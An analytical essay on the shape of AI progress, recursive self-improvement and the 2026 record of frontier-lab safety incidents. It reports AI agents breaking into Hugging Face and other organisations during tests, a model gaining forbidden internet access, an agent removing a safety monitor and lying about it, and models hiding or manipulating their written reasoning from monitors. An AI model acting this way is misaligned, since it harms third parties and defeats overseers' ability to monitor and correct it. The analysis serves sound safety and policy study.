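Altman is calm because he expects the curve to continue, but some people are calm because they expect it to stop. Hartmann's *Exponential AI takeoff is a myth* (2023) argued that AI would soon reach limits of computing power, algorithms, training data, scientific progress and the predictability of the world, which "gives us more time to adapt". A reader can't combine the two reassurances, because evidence for one premise is evidence against the other.

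Hartmann's best argument is that new facts about drugs or physics require experiments, which take time however clever the experimenter is. A program can play millions of games of Go against itself because a computer can simulate the whole game, but nobody can simulate the whole world. The need for experiments remains a serious limit on what AI can do in the laboratory, but Hartmann's argument was too pessimistic as a forecast about AI models. Hartmann thought developers had already used most of the useful text and could expect only small improvements from the rest, yet the best score on Epoch's index has since risen by about 40 points. Alexander notes that researchers have kept inventing new ways to generate data, though nobody knows how long they can continue.

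One commenter on Hartmann's essay agreed that growth would be sigmoid but expected it to level off far above human ability. A limit that high offers no protection, so people who rely on a limit need to argue that it lies below the dangerous level. Hartmann's claim that AI will level off near the ability of a very intelligent person with all human knowledge is the least supported part of the essay.

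Computing power is the best measured of the possible limits on AI progress. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, cite estimates that the stock of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year and the staff of the leading companies two- to threefold. Four more years at 3.3-fold would multiply the stock of chips by almost 120. Cunningham and colleagues warn that electricity, capital or the growth of the wider economy may limit this expansion.

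A model by Toby Ord helps to explain why the time horizon needs so much input. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, summarises it as a constant risk of failure for each unit of human working time in a task. If h is the 50% horizon, the chance of completing a task of length t is then

2^(−t/h)

and doubling h means halving the failure rate. Suppose that each halving takes three times as much computing power. Ten more doublings of the horizon would then take 59,000 times as much, unless better algorithms supplied part of the gain.

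Tadepalli cites an estimate that better algorithms account for 46% of the growth in the time horizon and more computing power for the rest. If computing power stopped growing and algorithms kept improving at the same rate, a four-month doubling time would lengthen to about 8.7 months (4/0.46). During a two-year response, the horizon would then grow about sevenfold instead of 64-fold. The slowdown could be greater, because researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. According to an estimate in Cunningham and colleagues, about 90% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went to experiments and only 10% to final training runs.

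Rising costs are a related reason to expect the curve to flatten. On the economics blog Noahpinion, *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* describes work by Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, who find that AI progress has accelerated but that each unit of it costs more than the last. Spending that grows exponentially can still buy a steady number of index points a year, so rising costs flatten the curve only if investors stop increasing their spending fast enough.

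Todd raised a similar doubt in May 2026 in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, suggesting that Claude Mythos Preview might owe its strength to an unusually large increase in training compute that Anthropic couldn't sustain. METR later saw the company's internal data and, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration at Anthropic. That makes Todd's explanation less likely, though it doesn't remove the limits on future growth.

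### How long a trend of unknown cause should last

Alexander accepts that every exponential ends. He thinks the best way to predict the end is to understand the process, as an engineer could have worked out the top speed of a ramjet. He argues that people who don't claim to understand AI should use Lindy's Law, under which a trend of unknown cause will probably last about as long again as it already has.

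The rule follows from one assumption, that we are observing the trend at a random moment in its life. If it has already lasted a years, let u be the share of its life that has passed. Its total life is a/u, and it ends within the next r years if u is greater than a/(a + r). Since u is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1,

P(end within r years) = 1 − a/(a + r)

Alexander dates the present era of AI from 2019, so a is 7. The chance of an end within two years is 1 − 7/(7 + 2), or 22%, and the chance reaches one half after seven years. (He speaks of lasting another seven years "on average", but under this rule the average is infinite, because a few trends last enormously long. Seven years is the median.)

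The estimate depends heavily on when the trend started. If it began with the first GPT model, which Alexander dates to 2017, the chance of a change within two years is 18%. But Alexander also says that the trend's age should be counted from its last change of shape, and Epoch dates such a change to April 2024. The faster trend was about two years old when he wrote, which gives a 50% chance of another change within two more years. The rule doesn't predict whether that change would speed progress up or slow it down.

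It is also doubtful that we are observing the trend at a random moment, as Lindy's Law assumes. People began to argue about AI trends because growth had become spectacular, and a trend that is using up a finite resource may be spectacular just before it ends. Under Lindy's Law, a seven-year-old trend has a 12.5% chance of ending in the coming year and a fourteen-year-old one less than 7%, so a trend becomes less likely to end as it ages. Exponential growth in the demand for chips and electricity should have the opposite effect. Kurzweil's lily pads had been spreading for months, so Lindy's Law would have implied months more growth, but they filled the lake in a few weeks.

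Alexander would answer that knowledge such as the size of the lake should replace the rule. He challenges anyone who expects AI progress to stop below some frightening level to either present a model of the process or explain why the default doesn't apply. The challenge is fair, and it rules out using "all exponentials become sigmoids" as a reason for calm about the next few years, though the 22% itself deserves little confidence.

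### How AI research by AI could steepen the curve

Until recently, people did nearly all the work of improving AI. In recursive self-improvement, AI systems do the research that produces more capable successors, so the output of the process becomes one of its inputs. A trend measured while people did the research may then be a poor guide to future progress.

Suppose that the first doubling takes d months and each later doubling takes b times as long as the one before. The time for n doublings is

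d + d·b + d·b² + … + d·b^(n−1) = d · (1 − b^n) / (1 − b)

When b is 1, every doubling takes d months and growth is exponential. When b is above 1, growth slows. When b is below 1, the doubling time shrinks towards zero, and any number of doublings fits within d/(1 − b) months. With d = 4 and b = 0.9, that is 40 months.

| Doublings completed | Months if b = 0.9 | Months if b = 1 | Months if b = 1.1 |
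|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 16 | 20 | 24 |
| 10 | 26 | 40 | 64 |
| 20 | 35 | 80 | 229 |

Nothing real can double infinitely often, so some limit would stop the process before month 40. But the difference between the accelerating case and the exponential shows late. After five doublings the accelerating case is less than four months ahead, and the models METR measures typically sit more than three months off their own trend line. At month 20 it is about three times as high as the exponential, a gap smaller than the width of METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.5. At month 30 it is fifty times as high. The acceleration therefore goes from doubtful to unmistakable in ten months, less than half the time a two-year response would take.

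Cunningham and colleagues explain what determines b. They call A the efficiency of AI algorithms, which doubles when developers can reach the same ability with half the training compute. Suppose that the number of researchers and chips stays fixed, and that a 1% rise in A raises the speed at which A improves by E%. If E is below 1, growth slows as A rises. If E is above 1, it accelerates without any outside help. In terms of the doubling formula,

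b = 2^(1 − E)

so b = 0.9 corresponds to an E of only about 1.15.

In industries from farming to semiconductors, E has been well below 1. Ideas get harder to find, so steady progress takes more and more researchers. AI adds a second way for progress to feed on itself, because more efficient algorithms make AI more capable, and more capable AI finds better algorithms. The strength of this loop is the product of the strengths of its two steps, so one weak step keeps the whole loop weak.

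With fixed inputs, growth would be exponential only if E were exactly 1, which Cunningham and colleagues describe as a knife edge. A less delicate explanation for the exponential growth of recent years is that chips and staff have also grown exponentially. The straight line in the charts is therefore compatible with a wide range of values for E, and nobody can tell from it what will happen when AI replaces the researchers or when the number of chips stops growing.

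Steepening may also be temporary. Suppose training has two stages of equal cost and AI learns to improve only the second. Even if AI makes that stage free, the total cost only halves, and the gains then stop until something improves the first stage. Cunningham and colleagues call this a growth spurt and think such spurts are likely, because AI helps most where results are easy to check. The change of slope in 2024 may have been one. According to a note to the forum post *METR Time Horizons*, the 80% horizon seems to have stagnated after GPT-4, caught up rapidly while companies expanded reinforcement learning (training models by rewarding successful attempts), and then returned to its earlier slope.

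An acceleration could also stay narrow, with AI improving quickly at coding, mathematics and its own algorithms but not at most economically useful work. That could still be dangerous, because it might well include breaking into computers, where success is also easy to check since the attacker either gets in or doesn't.

### How strong the feedback is

In September 2026 Cunningham and colleagues made a rough estimate of whether the loop could sustain itself. Each point gained on Epoch's index would have to raise the productivity of AI research by at least 15%. Reports from engineers suggested that the actual figure had been about 9% since coding agents appeared. Five points correspond roughly to one doubling of the time horizon, so research productivity would need to double each time the horizon does (1.15⁵ ≈ 2). At 9% a point, it rises by a factor of about 1.5. They concluded that AI was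 not in a self-sustaining acceleration but that the return was increasing, and they didn't rule out such an acceleration in the near future.

Tadepalli reached a less settled answer in October. In his model, software alone can drive an explosion only if two conditions hold. Each time total research effort doubles, the amount of research that AI can do with a given stock of chips must more than double. AI must also take over the remaining human tasks quickly enough that they don't hold up everything else. Efficiency alone isn't enough, because a laboratory would still have to wait for people to finish the tasks AI can't do. Nor are new abilities without greater efficiency, since they only spread the same chips over more tasks.

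Tadepalli expresses each condition as a ratio that must exceed 1. His central estimate is 3.45 for the takeover of human tasks but only 1.07 for efficiency. When he drew the uncertain inputs at random 200,000 times, both ratios exceeded 1 in 49% of the draws. He says this figure is not the probability of an explosion. It is near one half because the efficiency estimate is so close to 1.

The 1.07 comes from comparing an efficiency gain of about 2.5-fold a year with growth in research staff of about 2.4-fold. The efficiency gain is very uncertain, and his range for it runs from 1.5-fold to 7.5-fold. An explosion never happened in the fifth of the draws with the slowest efficiency gains, but it happened in 85% of the fastest fifth. Learning the rate of efficiency gain would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, compared with 24% for learning all the other inputs together.

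His result can also be converted into the doubling formula for the long run, if doublings are counted in total research effort, net of duplicated work. The central estimate gives a b of about 0.95. The 95% interval for the weaker of his two ratios runs from 0.43 to 1.47, so past data are compatible with either an abrupt acceleration or a marked slowdown. The model leaves out the chips that experiments need, which may be the tightest bottleneck, and it doesn't cover fully automated research.

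Anthropic has tried to measure automation directly. According to Tadepalli, it sorted its research on models into 378 kinds of task, weighted them by staff time and rated how far AI had automated each. In September it reported that Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February, though its own models made the ratings. At that point it had not found a sustained doubling of its pace. The two findings are consistent, because even if the 26% took no time and nothing else changed, the work as a whole would go only 1/(1 − 0.26), or about 1.35, times as fast.

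In May 2026 METR (2026), an outside reviewer, judged that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about AI research. The staff survey behind that conclusion was small and coarse, and the report did not consider that research could accelerate substantially before AI had fully automated it. In July METR (2026) estimated how much total output would rise if Anthropic's researchers produced eight times as much code. If coding had taken half their time, a standard economic formula gives a total output of 8^0.5, or 2.8, times the old level. Every formula METR tried gave more than 2, but these results hold only if the new code is as good and as concise as the old.

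In November, METR estimated that progress was running at roughly twice its earlier pace, a stronger claim than Anthropic had made in September. METR's guess, according to Infobae, was that about 80% of the acceleration came from AI. On that guess, the pace without the added help from AI would have been only about 1.2 times the old one. *METR Time Horizons* had forecast that AI would double the pace of research only around early 2028, when models might handle six-month tasks. If METR is right, something close to that effect arrived more than a year early, while people were still running the research and using AI mainly as an assistant.

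This is the best evidence so far that feedback has begun to bend the curve. It doesn't show that b is below 1 or that the loop could sustain itself, because Anthropic's computing power was growing throughout. In informal polls, employees said the newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive, but METR treated this as very weak evidence. Even if they were right, a twelvefold gain for individuals had produced only a twofold gain for the company, so something else was limiting its progress. METR saw no major bottleneck that would stop further gains over the next 12 months, but it had changed its mind about this several times and wasn't confident.

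Naam makes the sceptical case in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, published in September. He expects very rapid progress but calculates that the feedback loop of AI improving AI would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. Agents working alone succeeded only 86% of the time on OpenAI internal research tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes. A chart from Anthropic showed AI collaborating on or leading more than 90% of research tasks but completing none entirely by itself. Naam infers that a system that can carry out months of research on its own is a long way off.

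His figures are strong evidence against an imminent runaway but weaker evidence against acceleration, since METR found a doubling without much autonomous work. His estimate of the missing strength is also far higher than Cunningham and colleagues' results imply, since their 9% would have to rise only about 1.7-fold to reach 15%. Because these estimates of the gap differ so much, we can't infer much from them about when it will close.

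On Noahpinion, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel is the main optimist about the loop's strength. He argues that AI research resembles mathematics because people can check the answers and give AI thousands of rounds of practice. He adds that an automated researcher working ten times as fast as a person, day and night, would do about 50 times as much in a week. But AI research needs more equipment than mathematics, because researchers have to train models to find out whether an idea works. Having 50 times as many ideas would help much less if there were only enough chips to test the same number as before.

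According to the article, the distinction probably doesn't matter much. In three years AI went from being unable to add four-digit numbers reliably to solving a problem that had defeated all mathematicians, and nobody calls that an explosion. The article adds that halving the pace of progress would delay a true explosion by only a few years. In the example above, if every doubling took twice as long, the end would move from month 40 to month 80. That delay would be a poor substitute for preventing a catastrophe, but it would leave time for a law that takes two years to come into force and for a second law to correct it.

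### What would separate the three shapes

A forecaster can begin with the doubling times. Growth is exponential if successive doublings on the same tests take equally long, slower than exponential if they lengthen, and faster than exponential if they keep getting shorter. One shorter doubling isn't enough to show this last pattern, since a temporary spurt would also produce one.

Epoch AI has fitted several shapes to its data, including a straight line, a line with a break, and curves that steepen gradually. It chooses between a line with a break and one without by weighing how well each fits against how many parameters it uses. The smooth curves can only steepen, so the comparison was a better test for acceleration than for a gradual levelling-off. A line with a break has a constant slope after the break, whereas a growing feedback loop should make the slope keep rising. GPT-6 Astra's score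 fitted a constant slope since 2024, and Anthropic's internal models suggest a rising one.

The doubling times can mislead unless one also knows what resources went into the progress. If AI companies slow down voluntarily, as several promised to do in the autumn of 2026, the curve will flatten even if no technical limit has been reached. If investors double the supply of chips, it may steepen even if AI is not improving itself. The clearest sign of a self-sustaining loop would be doubling times that keep shrinking while the number of chips and researchers stays the same, and that of a plateau would be doubling times that keep lengthening while both grow as fast as before.

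No company is likely to hold its chips and staff constant as an experiment, so researchers need other evidence. Tadepalli wants better data on how fast the cost of reaching a fixed level of performance is falling at the leading companies. Cunningham and colleagues ask for the same rate, the companies' research spending on people, data and computing power, and the share of technical advances that AI produced. Some of this may become public. In a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defends the cuts to METR's report but says the company plans to publish its own analysis of its pace within weeks.

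## Whether gradual release has given time to learn and respond

Whether progress speeds up or slows down, the optimistic argument depends on people learning from one AI system before the next arrives. OpenAI made that idea company policy years ago, so we can test it against what has happened since. Most of the evidence dates from 2026.

### The GPT-2 release

In February 2019 OpenAI announced its language model GPT-2 but released only a smaller version, because it feared that people would use the full model to mass-produce deceptive, biased or abusive text. In its 2025 statement on safety, OpenAI attributes this "outsized caution" to its earlier belief that AGI would arrive suddenly.

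Miles Brundage, who used to lead policy research at OpenAI, disputes this history. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts away from sudden AGI breakthrough theory*, he argues that OpenAI had already released GPT-2 gradually, following the philosophy it now presents as new. He adds that many safety experts welcomed the caution, given what people knew at the time.

If Brundage is right, OpenAI has switched to a faster kind of gradual release. In 2019 it published a small version of GPT-2, watched what people did with it, and published the full model later that year. Under the 2025 policy, each new model is a small step from the last, and OpenAI holds one back only as an exception. The full GPT-2 caused no disaster, but that doesn't make the delay a mistake, since OpenAI couldn't have known that beforehand.

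### The record of 2026

OpenAI rates the dangerous abilities of its models under its Preparedness Framework. On 5 February it treated GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, as "High" in cyber ability, the first time it had done so at a launch, and described this as a precaution. Just under seven months later, on 1 September, it named GPT-6 Astra its first model at "Critical", the highest level, in *Path to Astra*. That gap is less than a third of the two-year wait before the EU could enforce its AI Act on such models. On 3 September OpenAI began to roll out a version of Astra that refuses advanced cyber requests, and limited the full abilities to a small group of testers.

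Anthropic had faced a similar decision in April with Claude Mythos Preview, which could break the security of widely used operating systems and browsers, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain*. The company at first gave access to only about 40 organisations so that defenders could start repairs early.

Between 11 and 13 July, OpenAI agents in a cyber evaluation broke into Hugging Face. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later. METR investigated and reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had taken part, apparently mainly to find out how the evaluation scored them. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* explains that OpenAI had run the models without their usual safeguards because it expected the test environment to contain them.

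On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had breached three real organisations during badly configured tests going back to April. It reported a fourth incident in September. Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* also lists Google among the companies whose AI has reportedly misbehaved.

OpenAI then stopped part of its training for two weeks in August and kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold until 28 August. Anthropic halted outside cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. On 20 September an OpenAI research model in training gained limited internet access it was not supposed to have. OpenAI stopped training and testing its most capable models for 11 days, according to ITHome's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese report on the company's later account. On 28 September The Wall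 Street Journal reported that OpenAI had also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. The model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

Training restarted on 1 October. On 23 October OpenAI announced that its frontier models would train without internet access until it had better safeguards, and The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported the overhaul the next day. That month OpenAI also disclosed that a GPT-6 Astra agent had removed a safety monitor from some code and lied about it, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026). The shelved release did not delay the series for long. By 2 December, nine weeks after the Journal's report, OpenAI was offering models numbered 6.2, according to *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned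 Grok Build access to its models* (2026).

### What the companies learned

People survived all of these failures and could study them. After the Hugging Face breach, Brian Jackson of the consultancy Info-Tech Research Group told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the models had been trying to finish a task that people had set. They had not chosen their own goals or become able to sustain themselves, and OpenAI could still shut them down. As gradualists had roughly predicted, a system of limited ability failed in public view before a much stronger one could fail in the same way.

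OpenAI then cut most of the connections through which models in training might reach the internet and set AI agents to attack the rest. The agents found weaknesses in almost every remaining service, and the company repaired them and told the suppliers. Its agents now practise on a stored copy of parts of the web. ITHome describes a control room that can stop the output of research jobs within 35 seconds of an order. OpenAI also asks for more evidence of good behaviour throughout training, and admits that this slows releases.

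A little over three months passed between the breach and the announcement of offline training, which is quick compared with legislation. Amodei compares the pace of political institutions to that of Treebeard, the sentient tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a full day to say hello.

In November, Anthropic also put off training its next model, and Amodei stressed that no incident had prompted the delay. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that Anthropic had moved dozens of engineers from improving its models to safety and security work, was moving more than a hundred other employees, and had fixed over 18,000 internal vulnerabilities. Smaller research projects continued, and Amodei expects them to make up for some of the lost time.

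### What they learned late

Hugging Face disclosed the July attack before OpenAI knew that its own agents were responsible. Anthropic told the public about its models' break-ins possibly three months or more after the first one. Such delays reduce the time to respond that gradual progress is supposed to provide.

The first fix was also too narrow. OpenAI reduced its models' routes to the internet after July but kept some for record-keeping and logins, and in September a model got out again. The company had learned to close the openings it knew about, but it didn't conclude that training should have no live internet access until after the second incident.

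Survival is weaker evidence than it looks. California sued OpenAI in November, and its attorney general, Rob Bonta, alleges that Hugging Face was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Take that figure at face value, and suppose that every incident had the same independent chance q of ending in catastrophe. The chance of surviving all 80 is

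(1 − q)^80

which is still 5% when q is 3.7%. A run of 80 survived incidents is therefore compatible with a risk of about one in 27 each time, and at that rate another 80 would very probably include a catastrophe. The calculation also assumes that later incidents will involve systems no stronger than the earlier ones.

Much of the year's learning came outside public release, the part of the policy that OpenAI had defended. The July agents were in an evaluation, and the September model was still in training. In 2025 OpenAI had named secure, controlled settings as a place to test models too risky to release, but the July breach began in such a setting. The company has since concluded that it can't rely on isolation alone to contain its most capable models.

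No law required most of these responses. Axios points out that no regulator made Anthropic restrict Mythos Preview, and other companies might not do the same. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded the non-profit Guidelight AI Standards, told Fortune (2026) that the pauses were a good first step, but he wanted slowdowns that outsiders could predict and verify, and thought that serious preventive controls still seemed to be missing. OpenAI says that its September pause came at a "real competitive cost" and that it doesn't know whether its rivals follow comparable standards. That is a reason to credit the company for pausing, but also to doubt that it will always do so.

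### Pachocki's warning

Two weeks before the September incident, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had argued that the methods for controlling AI might fall behind the models. In *An Alien Mind* (2026), he recalls a night in mid-2023, after the first good results from training a model to reason, when he and a colleague sat in the office trying to absorb that they would live to see machines meaningfully smarter than themselves. He now strongly expects, based on internal results, that the present speed of progress could last until AI improves itself. If development continues on its current path, he expects the next few years to bring "further capability jumps of equal or larger magnitude".

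Pachocki's "jumps" can be compatible with OpenAI's picture of a continuous world, because he is comparing the next few years with the previous three. Jumps the same size as those of the previous three years would fit a smooth exponential, and only larger ones would require a steeper curve. Neither kind has to be a discontinuity in AI Impacts' sense.

OpenAI noticed around 2017 that more computing power kept giving better results across several projects. Pachocki also says that, over periods of several years, AI still becomes steadily more intelligent as developers train it on larger computers, and he cites Kurzweil's predictions with approval. But he calls single training runs experiments whose results sometimes surprise the people who run them and become harder to interpret as the systems improve.

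Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, accepts most of what the company said in 2025 about the shape of AI progress but draws a different lesson from it. OpenAI had called the steady growth of AI's usefulness an advantage for safety, whereas Pachocki wrote in 2026 that nobody is prepared for a continued rapid rise in machine intelligence. He believes no laboratory has solved alignment and monitoring well enough "to continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". He hopes voluntary slowdowns will become common until the industry has shared safety standards, which he wants governments to make compulsory and outside auditors or public agencies to enforce.

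OpenAI reported its own acceleration on the same day. *An OpenAI slowdown, argued by the man running research* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents were doing 3.1 days of work for every day of human work. Fortune (2026) adds that in mid-August researchers were running more experiments each than at any time since OpenAI began counting in January 2025. Pachocki says that OpenAI can stay at the frontier only by working towards recursive self-improvement, but that this doesn't make a great acceleration the right choice for everyone collectively.

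His argument takes the familiar form that developers are in a race none of them can leave on its own. But in *An Alien Mind*, a commentary on the essay, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) observes that developers can steer progress and have so far steered it largely towards self-improvement. For example, Pachocki himself says that OpenAI could make its models better at mathematics with more effort, but puts self-improvement and automated safety research first.

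### Whether safety lessons carry over

Learning from the current system helps with the next one only if both fail in similar ways. Pachocki thinks this is the central difficulty of alignment. As AI systems become smarter, they work with more abstract ideas and in situations further from their training, and nobody has a satisfactory theory of how they will extend what they learned.

Pachocki describes two main ways of teaching good behaviour. In the first, developers reward a model for following a written set of principles. This works well on average but depends on which situations the training covered. During the Hugging Face attack, the agents followed a rule against manipulating people but ignored the spirit of other values they had learned in other settings. The second method draws on the model's general knowledge of how a well-behaved assistant thinks, but heavy training on hard goals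 can teach the model to twist good-sounding reasoning to justify whatever reaches the goal. He thinks something like this probably happened in recent incidents with another company's model.

Developers therefore need to check what a model has learned, which OpenAI does mainly by reading the model's written reasoning. The company rewards results but tries not to reward or punish the reasoning, so the model has no direct incentive to hide bad intentions there. Pachocki reports that OpenAI can rely on this method less and less, because models now mix their reasoning with messages and other work that developers do have to supervise. Models have also become better at manipulating their own reasoning, and much smarter even when they don't write any reasoning down.

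A monitor that reads a model's written reasoning can become less useful even if it stays just as accurate on what it reads. Suppose it catches 95% of the bad plans that appear in the reasoning. If 90% of bad plans appear there, it catches about 86% of all bad plans (0.95 × 0.9). If a later model writes down only half of its bad plans, the same monitor catches about 48%, and the share it misses more than triples. A developer who counted only the plans it caught might think the later model was safer.

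In 2025 OpenAI said it was looking for safety methods that "improve rather than break with increasing AI intelligence". Pachocki says OpenAI's main monitoring method has been weakening as models get smarter. He doesn't think the problem is necessarily insurmountable, and hopes to combine reading models' written reasoning with monitors that look directly at their internal activity. He also says that GPT-6 Astra is significantly better aligned than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, so some lessons do carry over. He worries that such progress may not keep ahead of progress in intelligence.

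New abilities are a separate problem, because developers can't draw lessons about an ability that no system has shown yet. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) published OpenAI's perplexity scores as logarithms, so a score of L means that the typical probability a model assigns to the correct next token is e^(−L).

| Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the next token | What OpenAI saw or expects |
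|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 37% | GPT-3.5, fluent conversation |
| 0.91 | 40% | GPT-4, useful step-by-step reasoning |
| 0.76 | 47% | Answers to open problems in mathematics |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | 50% to 51% | Further major abilities, of unknown kind |

OpenAI had been giving its models open mathematical problems for over a year, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits, Warns Of Major Breakthroughs*. After the company moved to the model at 0.76, answers to long-standing questions came one after another. Anyone who had used the earlier failures to predict what the next model could do would have been wrong. Pachocki says OpenAI may not be testing for the abilities that come next.

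The table makes the thresholds look tidier than they are, because he saw the abilities before assigning them to levels. The scores also come from OpenAI's internal code, so outsiders can't check them, as Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* points out.

### What the public doesn't see

A laboratory can improve its models continuously while the public sees large jumps between releases. If a company's best internal model doubles in some ability every four months and the company releases a model every six, each release is 2.8 times as strong in that ability as the last. If the company holds one back for safety reasons and continues its research, the next release is 8 times as strong as the last public model, even though progress inside the company was smooth throughout.

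That puts the two aims of gradual release in conflict. Holding back a dangerous model protects people from it, but also denies them the chance to get used to it and makes the next release a bigger jump. Anthropic's limited release of Mythos Preview was a compromise that let a few dozen organisations learn before everyone else had to. Pausing research too would keep the jump small, which is one reason to pace training as well as release.

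The gap exists in practice. Zvi notes a further gap on OpenAI's perplexity graph between GPT-6.2 and the next internal model. A model can also do harm before release. Once OpenAI's employees start to use a model internally, they can give it access to more of the internet and more of the company's messages, code and infrastructure. ITHome reports that OpenAI regards this stage as riskier than training.

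Outsiders have been getting less information. A Stanford index of how much AI companies disclose about their models fell from 58 to 40 points out of 100 in a year, according to Axios. But in November OpenAI agreed to give four outside organisations access to its internal work. Apollo Research will examine whether models, including unreleased ones, could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice. METR will assess alignment and monitoring during the company's largest reinforcement learning run. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests, and Goodfire will study models while they train.

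The new assessments could give outsiders warning well before a release if the assessors are allowed to publish what they find. Anthropic's cuts to METR's report are a reason to doubt that they will be. ITPro notes that OpenAI linked the assessments to the White House accord that six companies signed in September, which is voluntary and can't be enforced in court.

### The limits that OpenAI proposed in November

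Pachocki's second essay proposed that developers agree on levels of perplexity, combined with other measurements, that none of them will pass until people can understand and monitor AI better. One possible condition for passing them would be a successor to monitoring AI by reading its written reasoning. He saw a need for haste because AI might help find fundamental improvements in training "as soon as 2027", and he doubted that it would speed up safety research enough to match. His evidence for an acceleration in 2026 is less alarming than it sounds, since OpenAI attributes that year's steeper progress mainly to long-term research and investment in computing, and only partly to automation.

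Altman supported the proposal and went further on 30 November, when he and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said they "would rather never build superintelligence" than surrender humanity's control over its future (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). They want limits on how far AI may surpass people, which can rise as safety methods and human abilities improve. They argue that people might lose control of even a perfectly aligned system if it were too far beyond their understanding.

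Sam Altman, who wrote *The Gentle Singularity*, still thought the curve of AI progress was smooth, but he had decided that following it all the way up might not be safe. On X he called this "not a natural position for me to be excited about", according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026).

The proposal doesn't say where the first limit would be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the agreement. International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) found similar gaps in Pachocki's version a week earlier. According to Diario TI, the proposal differs from Anthropic's plan mainly in who decides. OpenAI relies on an agreement between laboratories, while Amodei wants a law.

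As a modest first step, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones, according to Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*. If each generation took four months and the whole wait were added to each, growth over a two-year response would fall from 64-fold to about 42-fold.

Some observers doubt that the companies are sincere about slowing down. In June, Anthropic suggested an international mechanism for slowing AI, loosely modelled on nuclear missile treaties. Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, told Scientific American that he didn't think this was a genuine call to slow down and that Amodei wanted to keep going at full speed (*Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced*). The November delay is some evidence against his view, though six weeks is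 short and the smaller projects continued.

### Those who see no need to slow

Mark Zuckerberg, who runs Meta, implied on 15 September that the industry as a whole doesn't need to slow down. He pointed out that Meta had delayed its Muse model over safety and security concerns, which suggests that each company can hold back its own products when necessary. The delay shows that a company outside the campaign for pacing will sometimes wait. But delaying a release would not have prevented the July or September incidents, which happened in testing and training.

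President Trump also rejected new restrictions that month. He wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president, said later that the United States was not going to put on the brakes, and vowed on 29 September never to "stifle" AI. On this view, the president can step in when needed. That works only if he learns of the danger in time, and in July OpenAI itself needed a week to trace the attack to its own agents.

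Huxiu's *我们不能被硅谷“AI刹车论”吓住* ("We Can't Let Silicon Valley's 'AI Brake Theory' Scare Us," 2026) makes a more detailed case from China, in reply to Pachocki's first essay. It objects that he admits he can't fully understand AI and then proposes to build an AI researcher to solve the problem. It also argues that he can't consistently want everyone to slow down and OpenAI to stay in front, and predicts that only the second will happen. It traces the alarm to an old Western fear, familiar from *Jekyll and Hyde* and the *Terminator* films, that creations turn on their makers.

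The origin of a fear doesn't show whether it is justified. But the objection to the automated researcher is serious, because Pachocki's remedy depends on trusting, or being able to check, the work of a system that he says is getting harder to monitor. The commentary is less convincing when it says that people stay in control because they choose the data and can switch the system off. OpenAI was able to switch its agents off in July, but by then they had already broken into another company.

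The commentary's main practical argument is that slowing down would keep China behind. Suppose one developer is a year behind another and both double some ability every four months, so the follower is three doublings behind. If both slow to one doubling every eight months, the gap stays at three doublings, but the follower now needs two years to reach the leader's present level. So a speed limit that applies equally to everyone favours whoever is ahead. A capability limit like the one OpenAI proposed would instead let the follower catch up, because the leader would have to stop at the threshold.
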